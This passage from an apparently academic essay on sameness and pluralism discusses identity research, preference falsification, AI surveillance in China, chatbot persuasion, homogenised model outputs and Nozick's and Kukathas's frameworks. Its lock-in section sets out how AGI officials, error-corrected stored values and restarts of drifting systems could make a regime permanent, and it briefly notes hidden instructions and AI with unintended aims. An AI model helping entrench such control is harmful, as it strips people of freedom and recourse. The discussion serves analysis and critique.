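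In 2012, Maja Becker and colleagues made a much larger comparison of 4,751 people, mostly secondary-school pupils, from 21 cultural groups. Participants listed parts of their identity, such as "daughter" or "good at football", and rated how central each one was and how much it distinguished them from others. If people treat the distinguishing parts of themselves as more central, they probably have some motive to be distinct. The researchers used this indirect method because someone brought up to value modesty might deny wanting to be different if asked outright.

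The motive to feel distinct was no weaker in collectivist countries, and if anything slightly stronger, but people satisfied it differently. People in individualist countries felt distinct mainly by being different or separate from others, while those in collectivist countries relied more on their social position, such as being the eldest son or the person everybody asks for advice.

This is the best available reply to the charge of parochialism, although teenagers at school are not a cross-section of humanity, and a widespread wish for something does not make it good. It also suggests that in a village where everybody dresses and prays alike, one should look at whether people have separate roles. A midwife there may feel thoroughly distinct because she has delivered half of her neighbours. The villagers would lose more if their separate roles were abolished than if they all had to wear the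 same coat. The Identicals have no such roles, and neither would the citizens of a state that moved people from job to job as though they were interchangeable.

### What people hide

Satisfaction surveys rely on people saying what they think. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misstating what one thinks out of fear of how others will react. Unlike someone with an adaptive preference, a person who does this still wants what she cannot have but keeps quiet about it.

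Kuran used the idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone. He supposed that each person has a threshold, the share of the population that must already oppose the government before she will do so openly. Take ten people with these thresholds, in per cent:

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

In a group of ten, the first person protests whatever the others do. That makes 10 per cent, which is not enough for anyone else to join, so the other nine appear to support the regime. Now suppose an official insults the second person, and her threshold for joining drops from 20 to 10 per cent. She joins the first, and together they make 20 per cent, which is enough for the third person. Each new protester leads another to join until nine of the ten are protesting, although only the second person's threshold changed, and only slightly.

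An observer visiting East Germany just before the peaceful revolution would have seen a uniform and apparently loyal society. Most East Germans would have seen the same, since each could see only what the others were willing to show. Kuran cites a survey from a few months after the Berlin Wall fell in which 76 per cent of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

People have most reason to hide their discontent where deviance is most dangerous, so surveys will tend to overrate life in the harshest societies. Outsiders can also easily overestimate how uniform those societies are, because a ruler may have made only behaviour uniform. His subjects may then suffer from having to hide how different they are. Jakob suffers in that way if he stays in the village, but someone who really was like all his neighbours would not, because he would have nothing to hide.

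Kuran's theory also has a weakness, because thresholds can't be observed. After a revolution, anyone can say that people must have been hiding their views, and people who have just changed their minds have good reason to claim they always held their new views. If there is no revolution, people may be silent because they are afraid or because they are content.

### Why sameness is hard to isolate

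Gelfand measured the strictness of norms, Fischer and Boer measured cultural values, and Lichter and his colleagues counted informers. Each of these may go with uniformity, but none of these researchers measured how alike people were.

Even if a study measured sameness, more uniform societies probably differ from less uniform ones in other ways that affect well-being. Coercion and poverty would make sameness look worse than it is, while belonging would make it look better if people who live alike also look after one another. Nobody can say whether an uncorrected comparison would therefore exaggerate the harm of sameness or hide it. Statistical corrections help only if researchers can measure each influence well, and a few dozen countries are too few to separate the effects of so many influences.

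A better study would keep a person's own life the same and change how much the people around her resemble her. A university could do something close to this if it assigned new students to small halls of residence by lottery. Before they arrived, the students would describe their values, interests, temperament and daily habits. By chance, some would end up among people very like themselves and others among people who were not. A year later, researchers could estimate

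Wᵢ = a + bSᵢ + cXᵢ + eᵢ

Here Wᵢ is the well-being of student i, Sᵢ is her average similarity to the others in her hall, Xᵢ is her own characteristics, and eᵢ is everything else. Because a lottery decided who lived with whom, two students with the same characteristics would differ in S only by chance. If b were negative, living among similar people would have made students worse off, and neither a secret police nor a famine could explain the effect.

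The effect of similarity would still be mixed with that of belonging, since people often make friends more easily with those who resemble them. To separate the two, the university could also choose half the halls at random and give them shared meals and outings, which should bring students closer without making them more alike at the outset. Researchers could then see how much company improved students' well-being and whether similarity had any further effect.

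Students in a mixed university can find different people across the street, so we could learn little about a whole society from the experiment. Researchers would have to study places like the Hutterite colonies. Colony members share their property, which removes much of the difference in wealth between neighbours, and some elders are presumably stricter than others. A careful study would record separately what the elders punish and how much the members differ in work, tastes and opinions. It would follow people who left as well as those who stayed.

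It would also need to let people answer without exposing themselves. In a list experiment, researchers give half the participants four harmless statements and ask only how many are true of them. The other half get the same four and a fifth, such as "I would live differently if nobody here minded". If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.3, about 30 per cent probably agree with the fifth statement, but even the researchers don't know which people they are.

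These studies could show whether sameness makes people unhappy or frustrates their wishes. If it did neither, a hedonist or a desire theorist would have no reason to think it harmed the people studied. Kahane could accept the result and still believe that those people were missing something.

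## How AI could make people more alike

In the societies that Gelfand, Lichter and the others studied, people kept one another in line. Elders scolded, neighbours gossiped and informers wrote reports. AI could take over much of this enforcement. It could also make people more alike in places where nobody wants that.

A government could use AI to find people who deviate and punish them so that they stop. It could also use AI to shape what people want, so that few of them wish to deviate. Both would be enforced sameness. But people could also grow alike because hundreds of millions of them ask a handful of AI systems for ideas, advice and wording. This would be homogenisation, which could happen without anyone intending it, even in a free country.

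### Why totalitarian states did not last

The worry that technology might make tyranny permanent is older than today's AI. The economist Bryan Caplan described it for Econlib (2005). He observed that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than 13 years, and the Soviet Union and China both became much less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan asked whether totalitarian rule is bound to be brief or the world had been lucky.

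The chapter *The totalitarian threat* argues that totalitarian governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used the rest mainly to turn ordinary, selfish people into willing servants.

A ruler with that aim needs many helpers, and they can refuse. In October 1989 the security forces in Leipzig stood by while about 70,000 people marched against the East German government. That December the Romanian army changed sides, and within days soldiers shot the dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu.

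The ruler also has to know who disagrees with him. Suppose East Germany's 16 million people each spoke 16,000 words a day, roughly the figure researchers have found by recording people. Together they would have spoken 256 billion words a day. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day can read 120,000, so the Stasi would have needed more than two million full-time readers, about one East German in eight, to read transcripts of everything people said. In practice it had to guess whom to listen to and trust informers who might be lazy or spiteful.

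Finally, rulers grow old, and Caplan thought succession mattered most. A reader in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6* summarises his view that the Soviet Union collapsed because the leaders after Stalin gradually lost their nerve, ending with Gorbachev. His explanation was that a totalitarian state competing with freer ones must let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind. But leaders who have seen how people live elsewhere may stop believing in the system. He concluded that the great dangers were any technology that solved the problem of succession and any movement towards world government, which would leave no freer states to learn from.

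Writing for Econlib in 2008, he guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand years.

### How AI could remove these limits

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make a much stronger claim. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can, would make it technically possible to lock in a wide variety of values for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. A regime or a set of values is locked in when it has become practically impossible to reverse, as in the dystopias that Ord calls unrecoverable.

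1. AGI systems could staff the army, the police and the ministries, so a ruler would no longer depend on people who might refuse.
2. He could store a detailed record of what he wants, along with AGI systems that can work out how he would have judged new cases.
3. Computers can copy digital records exactly, and can repair a damaged copy by comparing it with others.
4. If an AGI official starts to drift from its original aims, other systems can notice and restart it from the stored version.
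5. If no outside power is strong enough to defeat this institution, it could go on indefinitely.

Digital records can be so durable because errors in one copy can be corrected from the others, which no one could do for Gorbachev's convictions. Suppose a ruler's instructions are stored in five places, and each copy of a given digit has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong between checks. If each check restores the majority value, the digit is lost only when at least three copies fail at once, which happens about once in 100,000 checks. With 11 copies, the digit is lost about once in two billion checks.

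AI also makes it cheap to monitor what people say. If a language model can read a million words for ten cents, it could read everything East Germans said in a day for about $26,000, excluding the cost of recording and transcribing it.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lock-in would be feasible, which doesn't show that it is likely. Lock-in also need not mean sameness. The same methods could preserve a constitution that protects eccentrics, and a regime could hold power forever without caring how its subjects dress or pray. Enforced sameness would become permanent only if the people who controlled the first locked-in institution wanted it.

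### Facial recognition and unrest in China

No government has an institution of AGI officials, but police forces can already buy simpler tools. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether Chinese police buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether it then prevents further unrest. They collected 9,267 news reports of protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 and matched them with government contracts in 344 prefectures, the level of local government below the province.

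Where unrest was one standard deviation higher, the police bought 0.20 standard deviations more facial recognition in the following quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. When Beraja and colleagues looked only at unrest that they could predict partly from the weather, the figure for facial recognition rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make the technology look as though it caused unrest. Beraja and colleagues got round this by using the weather again, since some conditions make protest more likely and no official chooses them. They estimated, in simplified form,

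Unrest = b₁ × AI + b₂ × Weather + b₃ × (Weather × AI) + controls

AI is the amount of facial recognition the police had bought by the previous quarter, and Weather is how much the current conditions favour unrest. Both are measured in standard deviations, as is unrest. In the basic version, b₂ was 0.92 and b₃ was −0.23. In a prefecture with an average amount of facial recognition, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more facial recognition, the same weather raised unrest by 0.69, a quarter less. Where police had also built up their stock of cameras, the effect of the weather fell by at least half.

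Facial recognition bought by banks, hospitals and schools made no such difference, which counts against the idea that well-run places just have both more technology and less unrest. Police forces that bought the technology also hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a small step towards a state that needs fewer enforcers. Within two years of a first contract from a place with recent unrest, a firm selling the technology had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, and its chance of starting to export had tripled.

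The evidence on prevention is less secure than the evidence on purchases. The estimate of b₃ is significant at the 5 per cent level only in the versions that control for population, and the police chose where the cameras went, whereas the weather was outside their control. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. They also counted protests, which does not show whether people became more alike, since a farmer who stays at home because a camera would recognise him may be as angry as before.

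### Surveillance and censorship since 2025

Language models let a government follow what people write as well as where they go. *The party's AI* (2025) covers the use of AI in China's policing, courts, prisons, online censorship and monitoring of ethnic minorities, and reports tests of how Chinese models treat politically sensitive images. It was published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that receives much of its money from the Australian government. Image censorship and the use of AI in criminal justice were among the areas that expanded fastest between 2023 and 2025, according to a summary in Schneier on Security's *Chinese Surveillance and AI* (2025). A co-author told a newspaper that AI allows the Party to monitor "more people, more closely, with less effort", according to Semafor's *China using AI for censorship and surveillance* (2025).

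The pressure is heaviest on people who are already different. KION, an American news outlet, reports ASPI's finding that state-funded Chinese companies are developing language models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean to monitor what people write in those languages. Until now, a minority language has given its speakers some privacy from officials who cannot read it. In Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), an interviewee advises activists to discuss sensitive matters face to face, but adds that in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region, individual precautions offer little protection.

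Some systems try to identify dissenters in advance. In May, the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) described profiles that estimate people's "political risk" before they do anything in public. It also cited a United Nations expert who calls Tibet a giant prison under constant digital monitoring.

Most of these accounts come from critics of the Chinese government, and they focus on what it has built or ordered, so they are weaker evidence of how much dissent the systems have prevented. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) is more cautious about AI's role in censorship. It reports that AI tools screen material first, but human censors still decide the ambiguous cases, because Chinese internet users write in slang and code that takes deep cultural knowledge to understand. So far, AI has made censors more productive but has not replaced them.

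### Shaping what people want

Punishing difference doesn't change what people want, so a government that relies on it has to keep watching them. The rulers in Huxley's Brave New World had less policing to do because their citizens wanted the lives they were given. Past regimes tried to shape people's wishes through schools, newspapers and youth movements, but they had to give everyone much the same message, and teachers could deliver it half-heartedly. A chatbot could answer each person's doubts privately, as often as they came up and with the same thoroughness every time.

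The Chinese state already controls some of what chatbots tell people. In July, HRIC (2026) reported that developers increasingly build political requirements into the design of AI systems. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* discusses a test in which the website SpeechMap.ai asked several Chinese models 50 sensitive questions about China. The models leaned more towards the state's position when the questions were in Chinese. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* tested models from ten companies with links to China and found that outside developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official line. A user in Stockholm could therefore get the Chinese state's position from a product with a Swedish name.

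These tests measured what the models wrote, which readers may not believe. Other studies have measured whether AI changes people's beliefs. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that secretly favoured one side. Those people wrote more in favour of that side, and in a survey afterwards their own opinions had moved the same way. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had a chatbot argue with 2,190 Americans about conspiracy theories they believed. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still lower two months later.

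So a conversation with an AI system can change someone's mind for some time. However, Costello and colleagues used the chatbot to argue against claims that were mostly false, and a ministry defending a falsehood might be less persuasive. Changing someone's opinion on one question is also much more limited than the conditioning in *Brave New World*. The nearest real equivalent would be a state that gave every child the same AI tutor and companion from the age of three. We do not know how that would affect children's ambitions or tastes. If the conditioning worked, they might grow up to say in every survey that they were satisfied, and a defender of freedom would have to rely on Raz's point that manipulation violates people's independence even when they are pleased with the result.

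### Why such a regime might still fall

Cheap surveillance gives a ruler more data, but the data is misleading when people are frightened. The political scientists Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts called this the "authoritarian data problem" in 2023. The more harshly a government punishes dissent, the more people censor themselves, and the less an AI system can learn about dissent from what they write. If Kuran is right about 1989, even a perfect record of public behaviour would not have revealed the people who were waiting for others to protest first.

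Predicting who will rebel also produces false alarms. Suppose one in 10,000 of 16 million people is planning a protest, and a system correctly classifies 99 per cent of the planners and 99 per cent of everyone else. It would identify 1,584 of the 1,600 planners but also flag about 160,000 innocent people. A cruel government may not care, but if the police arrest a hundred loyal citizens for every planner, loyalty no longer keeps anyone safe, and people have less reason to conform.

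A ruler who replaces his generals with AI still has to trust the engineers who maintain the systems, any of whom might install a hidden instruction. He also has to trust that the systems have the aims he meant to give them, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. His heirs could change the stored instructions once they inherit the authority to do so. To prevent that, he would have to give up that authority while he is alive, and few dictators have been willing to give up any of their authority.

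80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* attributes the end of most totalitarian states to war, resistance and failed succession. AI might make resistance and succession less dangerous for a ruler, but he could still lose a war, and his enemies would have AI too. AI might also ease Caplan's dilemma. If AI systems did a closed country's research, it could keep up with its rivals without sending clever young people abroad, where they might become disillusioned.

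These objections make it hard to believe that a regime could last a million years while rival powers exist. They count less against a regime lasting two centuries, and people who lived and died under it would gain nothing from its eventual collapse.

### Different models, similar answers

Popular tools that give everyone similar answers can make people more alike, even without a regime enforcing sameness. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar language models' answers are. They chose 100 requests from real chatbot conversations that had many possible good answers, such as a request for a metaphor about time. They tested more than 70 models, having each answer every request 50 times, and reported on 25 of the models in detail.

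The researchers converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a computer could score how similar two answers were. A score of 1 would mean the same embedding. For each model and request, they averaged the scores of all 1,225 possible pairs of fifty answers. The average was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases, even though they had set the models to choose words with a good deal of randomness. Another setting, designed to produce more variety, reduced the most extreme repetition but still left 61 per cent of pairs above 0.8.

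Switching to another company's model may not avoid this, because different models also gave similar answers, with an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81. The 25 models' 1,250 metaphors about time fell into two main groups, a large one in which time was a river and a smaller one in which it was a weaver. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

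These scores should be read with some caution, because any two metaphors about time will be somewhat alike. Jiang and colleagues found that random pairs of answers scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but they warn that this is not a fair baseline for answers to the same request. A better baseline would be how similar 50 people's answers to that request are. In 2025, Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett made a similar comparison using standard creativity tests, and found that answers from different language models were more alike than answers from different people. The models that Jiang and colleagues describe date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may behave differently.

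Jiang and colleagues do not know why the models agree so much. They suggest that companies may train on overlapping data, or on text that other models wrote. They also had 25 people rate each answer in a large set, and found that AI judges' scores matched the human ratings less well where people's tastes differed. Developers use such judges in training, so a joke that a third of readers love and the rest find baffling could lose out to one that everybody finds mildly amusing.

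### Models for different countries

Perhaps the answer is to give each country its own model. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) tried this in *PLURAL*. They turned answers from 20 countries in an international values survey into about 500,000 examples, each with a question, a reply that fitted the respondent's values and one that did not. They then trained a separate copy of one small model for each of India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, using that country's examples.

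To test the copies, they used nine dimensions on which cultures differ, such as how far people accept hierarchy, with scores from 1 to 7. Each copy moved closer to its own country than the original model had been. The average error fell by between 16 per cent for Japan and 28 per cent for India. But the copies stayed much more like one another than the countries were. The distance between two profiles a and b is the average gap across the nine dimensions:

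D(a, b) = (|a₁ − b₁| + … + |a₉ − b₉|) / 9

The average distance was 0.494 between two countries and 0.089 between two copies, so the models kept only about 18 per cent of the variation. A different training method raised this to 30 per cent, which suggests that developers can avoid some of the loss.

Every copy could become more accurate even though so much of the difference between countries disappeared. Suppose that on one dimension the original model scores 5, country A scores 3 and country B scores 4. After training, A's copy scores 4.2 and B's scores 4.4. Both are closer to their targets, but the gap between them is only 0.2, while the gap between the countries is 1. Someone who checked only the accuracy of each model would not notice that the gap had shrunk.

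The country profiles came from surveys of middle managers. The main test used a single small model, so the 18 per cent figure may not hold for larger systems. The method also uses national averages, so even a perfect Indian model built this way would offer a Tamil fisherman and a Delhi lawyer the same average Indian's opinions. If both took its advice, India could become more uniform internally while remaining different from Brazil.

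### What happens to people's writing

People who use these models might copy their output, react against it or just borrow a phrase. Researchers can find out which in experiments that give AI to some writers and not to others.

In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Some worked alone, and others could get one idea, or up to five, from OpenAI's GPT-4. Readers judged the stories with AI ideas to be better written and more creative, especially when the writers were not very creative to begin with. But these stories were also roughly a tenth more similar to one another. Doshi and Hauser compared this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using the tool but together they produce a narrower range of stories.

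Writers may not notice that AI is making their ideas more like other people's, because each writer's own ideas can still be varied. Barrett Anderson, Jash Hemant Shah and Max Kreminski had 36 people look for ideas with ChatGPT and with a deck of cards that carry cryptic prompts for artists. Different people's ideas were more alike when they used ChatGPT, but each person's own ideas were about as varied as with the cards.

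AI can also make one group write more like another. In 2025, Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha studied 118 people in India and the United States, some of whom received AI writing suggestions. The suggestions made the Indians' writing more Western in style, and they saved the Americans more time than they saved the Indians.

Other researchers found no loss of variety, or even a gain. Yun Wan and Yoram Kalman repeated Doshi and Hauser's experiment in 2025, but had the AI produce ideas as ten invented characters with different backgrounds and tastes. The stories were as varied as those people wrote without AI. Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues asked more than 800 people from over 40 countries to think of new uses for everyday objects after seeing examples. Some saw only earlier participants' ideas, and others also saw some from ChatGPT. When a large share of the examples came from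 ChatGPT, the group's ideas became more varied, but individuals' ideas were no more creative.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Doshi and Hauser compared people who had AI ideas with people who had none. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared people who had AI ideas with people who had one another's, and people who can see what others are doing tend to copy. A tool that reduces variety among writers working alone could therefore increase it in a group whose members already copy one another.

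The effect of an AI system also depends on whether it imitates people or finds things they had missed. Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. After AI programs began to beat the best humans, players made better decisions and tried more moves that nobody had played before. Those programs had found new strategies for a game with a clear winner, whereas there is no such test for a wedding speech written by a chatbot.

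### Similar text and similar people

If a thousand people let the same program write their condolence letters, the letters will be similar, but the people's grief may differ as much as it did before. In an essay-writing experiment, Vishakh Padmakumar and He He distinguished the text a model contributed from the text people wrote themselves. People who wrote with a model that OpenAI had trained on human feedback produced more similar essays, while an earlier model without that training did not have this effect. The extra similarity came mainly from the model's sentences, and the sentences people wrote themselves were no less varied.

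Whether it is a loss when texts become more alike depends on why one objects to sameness. If variety matters because it is useful, something is lost as soon as the stories or proposals in circulation become more alike, even if the people writing them remain just as different from one another. Mill would worry about the faculties that writers stop using. On Kahane's account, a novelist may lose some individuality if her book resembles everyone else's, because the book is an achievement, but a clerk who lets AI word his invoices loses nothing that matters.

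AI makes people themselves more alike only if some effect remains after they stop using it. A few researchers have looked for such an effect. In *When ChatGPT is Gone* (2024), Qinghan Liu and colleagues had 61 students do creative tasks over a week, some with ChatGPT and some without. The students who used ChatGPT did better for five days, but when they had to work without it on the seventh day, their performance fell back to its earlier level, and it was no higher 30 days later. Their ideas, however, remained more similar to one another than the other students' ideas were. Harsh Kumar and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 1,100 people, which also ended with a round in which everyone worked without AI. In that round, people who had earlier used a language model sometimes did worse than those who had not.

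So there is some evidence of an effect that lasts a month, but it comes from 61 students doing tasks like inventing uses for an object. Their characters, friendships and plans may not have changed. Researchers have not followed people for years to see whether heavy users of the same system come to want the same things.

Hiromu Yakura and colleagues analysed recordings of lectures and podcasts and found that speakers used some words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", more often after its release. Some speakers may have been reading from scripts that ChatGPT wrote, and people have always picked up words from what they read. A shared vocabulary is also a shallow kind of likeness, and Kahane would not give it much importance.

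An effect that lasts only while people use AI would still matter if they never stopped using it. Someone who consults a chatbot about every essay, quarrel and job offer from the age of 12 may keep a distinctive character but rarely act on it. Her friends would mostly see choices she made with the chatbot's help, and her children would grow up among people who had made similar choices.

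## Which kinds of pluralism each view supports

People who dislike the prospect of uniformity often say they want a plural world, but they may want different things. One may hope that individuals will differ from their neighbours, another that groups within a country will keep their own customs, and a third that whole societies will differ from one another. These aims can conflict. If every city in the world had the same mix of churches, restaurants and subcultures, people would live among neighbours very different from themselves, but the cities would be much alike.

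### Two worlds with the same hundred ways of life

Suppose 100,000 people are divided equally among a hundred ways of life. In World A, the followers of each way of life have a valley to themselves. In World B, the same people live in one society and settle at random, so a fisherman may live between a monk and an actor. Assume that people in both worlds are equally happy and that nobody has forced them to live as they do.

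Two people picked at random from either world have a 99 per cent chance of living differently. For two people who live near each other, the chance is still 99 per cent in World B but zero in World A. Amartya Sen called arrangements like World A, in which traditions exist side by side without meeting, "plural monoculturalism".

Kahane remarks that strictly uniform cultures offer little individuality, which suggests he would prefer World B. Whether his theory supports that preference depends on whom we compare people with. If we compare a woman in World A with everyone alive, her way of life differs from that of 99,000 people and matches that of 999, and both numbers would be the same in World B. Kahane does suggest that belonging to a uniform group in a diverse society might put someone below the threshold of distinctness. For that to happen to her, if we simply add up the comparisons, each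 match would have to count against her about 99 times as heavily as each difference counts in her favour. Even then, she would be just as badly off in World B, because she would have the same 999 matches there.

The two worlds differ for her only if we limit the comparison to the people around her. She then lives like everyone else in World A, but differently from 99% of her neighbours in World B. Kahane is unsure about limiting the comparison this way, but his remark about uniform cultures makes most sense if he does.

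He also has reason to prefer World B because a more diverse society gives people more opportunities to cultivate differences. A woman there might learn her prayers from one neighbour and her trade from another, and end up with a combination nobody else has. But this prediction could be wrong. Neighbours also copy one another, so after a few generations World B might contain only a dozen ways of life.

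A defender of freedom will usually prefer World B too, because people there can see other ways of living and adopt them without leaving home. But she would have little objection to World A if the schools taught children about the other valleys and anyone could move. She wants people to be able to choose, even if they all choose fishing, while Kahane wants them to use their options to become distinct.

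On the Saturation View, it makes no direct difference where people live. MacAskill's draft includes a rule for two populations, P and Q, whose kinds of life are so unlike that they light up separate parts of his landscape:

V(P ∪ Q) = V(P) + V(Q)

If all hundred ways of life are that far apart, the value of each world is the sum of the values of its hundred groups, so the two worlds tie. The tie is less certain if we count experiences, as he prefers to. Each world would contain some experiences that the other lacks. A monk and an actor might become friends in World B, and a whole valley might sing the same hymn at dusk in World A. Nobody knows which world would contain more kinds of experience.

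Someone who values variety for its usefulness has reasons to keep the groups somewhat apart. In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated people who worked on a hard problem and copied any better solution they could see. Groups in which everyone could see everyone else's solution improved quickly but settled on a solution too early, so groups with fewer connections did better in the end, though they improved more slowly. Hanson's argument about customs that bind everyone also supports separate valleys. But valleys with no contact couldn't learn from one another, so the most useful arrangement is probably World A with some travellers.

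Communitarians have the strongest reason to prefer World A. In World B, only about one household in a hundred shares your day of rest. You could still meet those who do at a temple across the city, as urban congregations do, but you could not raise children in a village where any adult may correct them.

| View | Better world | Where it supports difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sameness is bad for each person | B if we compare people with their neighbours; a tie if we compare them with everyone | Among individuals |
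| The harm lies in lost freedom | B, unless people in A can easily leave | Wherever people choose it |
| Variety makes the world better | Roughly a tie | Anywhere in the world |
| Variety is useful | A, with some contact between valleys | Mostly among groups and societies |
| A shared way of life is good for its members | A | Among groups |

### Nozick's framework for utopia

Nozick thought that nobody should choose between such worlds on everyone else's behalf. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asks readers to imagine the world they would most like to live in, including its inhabitants. Every rational inhabitant may then do the same and leave for the world they imagine. If a reader makes herself a queen whom everyone obeys, her subjects will probably leave. A world is stable when none of its inhabitants can imagine another they would prefer that would also last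 if others were free to leave it.

Thousand Nations' *Robert Nozick's Framework For Utopia* (2009), an admiring account, points out that people in this model can leave a world or create one without giving anything up. Communities compete for members much as firms compete for workers, and Nozick concludes that each person receives from a community what he contributes to it. This should worry anyone who needs a lot of care. Communities that wanted to look after her would take her in, but the model gives her no claim on other communities.

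For the real world, Nozick proposed a minimal state that protects people's rights and lets them form whatever communities they like. He listed dozens of people, including Elizabeth Taylor, Socrates, Picasso and the Buddha, and asked whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. The communities need not share his politics. As the Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023) explains, one might be a commune, another might organise public life around worship, and possibly none would practise capitalism. Nozick added that even if one kind of community were best for everyone, people would be most likely to find it by trying many.

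Nozick also distinguished three sorts of utopian. The imperialistic sort would force everyone into one pattern, the missionary sort hopes to persuade everyone to join it, and the existential sort only wants the pattern to exist somewhere. His framework allows missionary utopians, so it could lead to World A, World B or a single way of life that everyone has freely joined. Nozick predicts that people will live in different ways, but his framework guarantees only their right to do so.

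### Why utopias sound uniform

A framework is hard to love because it gives people so little to picture. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, the American philanthropist Holden Karnofsky describes encountering this problem when he asked several hundred people online to rate descriptions of utopias. No description averaged as high as 4 out of 5. The best-rated one resembled Nozick's, with people free to do whatever they wanted if they left others alone. A utopia centred on government did very badly, although most respondents leaned left.

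Karnofsky thinks writers who describe utopias face a dilemma. If they describe daily life in detail, as the psychologist B. F. Skinner did in his novel *Walden Two*, the result sounds dull, alien and homogeneous, because one set of habits will appeal to only a small part of the population. If they describe only freedom and choice, readers can imagine keeping what they like about their own lives but have nothing definite to look forward to.

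This is a good reason to distrust one's first reaction to an invented society. A novelist who described World B by following one monk for a day could make the whole society sound like a monastery. Some of the uniformity readers notice in utopias, and perhaps in dystopias, may come from how few lives fit into a book.

The survey is much weaker evidence that people want a plural world. Respondents may have liked the winning description because it also promised that everyone would be wealthy and fulfilled and have plenty of friends. The description didn't mention people living differently from one another, so a society where everyone freely chose the same life, such as keeping bees, would fit it.

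In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky tries to escape the dilemma by imagining a waiting room with four doors. One leads to today's world without disease, hunger and a few other clear evils, one to constant pleasure, and two to worlds in between. Anyone may add another door. Each person also chooses whether to remember that she is free to leave at any time, or to forget this and find herself back in the waiting room after ten years, with the option of returning to the same life.

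The ten-year rule helps people who do not know that they could live differently, because it brings everyone back to the waiting room whether or not they have thought of leaving. But Karnofsky's citizens start out able to choose a door, while real people are born into a society that their parents have usually chosen.

### Strict islands in a free sea

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas would leave those parents largely alone. In *The liberal archipelago*, Kukathas (2003) argues that freedom of association is the fundamental principle of a free society. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that society is the sea in this archipelago and associations are the islands. On this view, associations can enforce rules that no liberal would accept, and the society is still liberal because people can form associations and move between them. Most liberals agree that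 people must be free to join and leave groups, but Norton notes that Kukathas is unusual in thinking this is enough.

World A would be a good society by this standard if its inhabitants could sail away. Kukathas does not require the valleys to teach their children about one another or to make leaving easy. In a 1997 essay on toleration, he accepted that his position would permit communities to leave children illiterate, arrange marriages or refuse ordinary medical treatment. He worried about the alternative, in which a central authority decides which ways of life are acceptable and imposes its answer on everyone. That worry is reasonable, because states have often persecuted minorities in the name of improving them.

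In *Living According to Conscience*, Baccarini and Perhat (2021) share his aim of protecting freedom of conscience but argue that a right to leave does not protect it well enough. For example, a woman might believe everything her church teaches except that women should keep silent in church. She must act against her conscience on that point if she stays, but leaving means giving up a form of worship that her conscience requires.

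A right to leave also does little for someone who has nowhere to go. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* distinguishes the right to exit from the right to exclude, and the right to exclude can defeat the right to exit. Suppose an outcast from one valley in World A applies to the other 99, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of accepting him. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.95⁹⁹, or about 0.6 per cent. If they all share the prejudice that drove him out, the chance is close to 100 per cent. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes how this could happen without anyone breaking a liberal rule. An association shuns one family and then also shuns any white person who refuses to join in, which produces a stable order much like apartheid. So an archipelago needs at least one large place, such as a city with laws against discrimination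 in jobs and housing, that must accept people nobody else wants.

### Women who have more reason to leave

Political theorists call people who are vulnerable within a minority group "internal minorities", although they may be half of its members. Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, made their situation central to the debate with her 1997 essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* She argued that defenders of group rights treated groups as if all their members had the same interests, and paid too little attention to the home, where people practise and pass on much of their culture and where men often control women.

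One of Okin's examples was polygamy in France. In the 1980s the French government quietly let immigrant men bring in more than one wife. When journalists eventually interviewed the wives, they said they had barely tolerated polygamy in Africa and found it unbearable in small French flats. Officials had treated the men's custom as the group's culture without asking the women. Okin wanted governments to include women in negotiations with minority groups, especially younger women, because older ones sometimes help enforce the groups' rules.

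In 2002 she turned to the right of exit. Girls in many strict communities receive less schooling than their brothers and marry younger, and their elders teach them that a good woman obeys. As women, they therefore have more reason to leave than the men do but are less able to. In World A, nearly all the women in a valley might stay despite an open road, because they have no money, cannot read the signs and would have to abandon their children.

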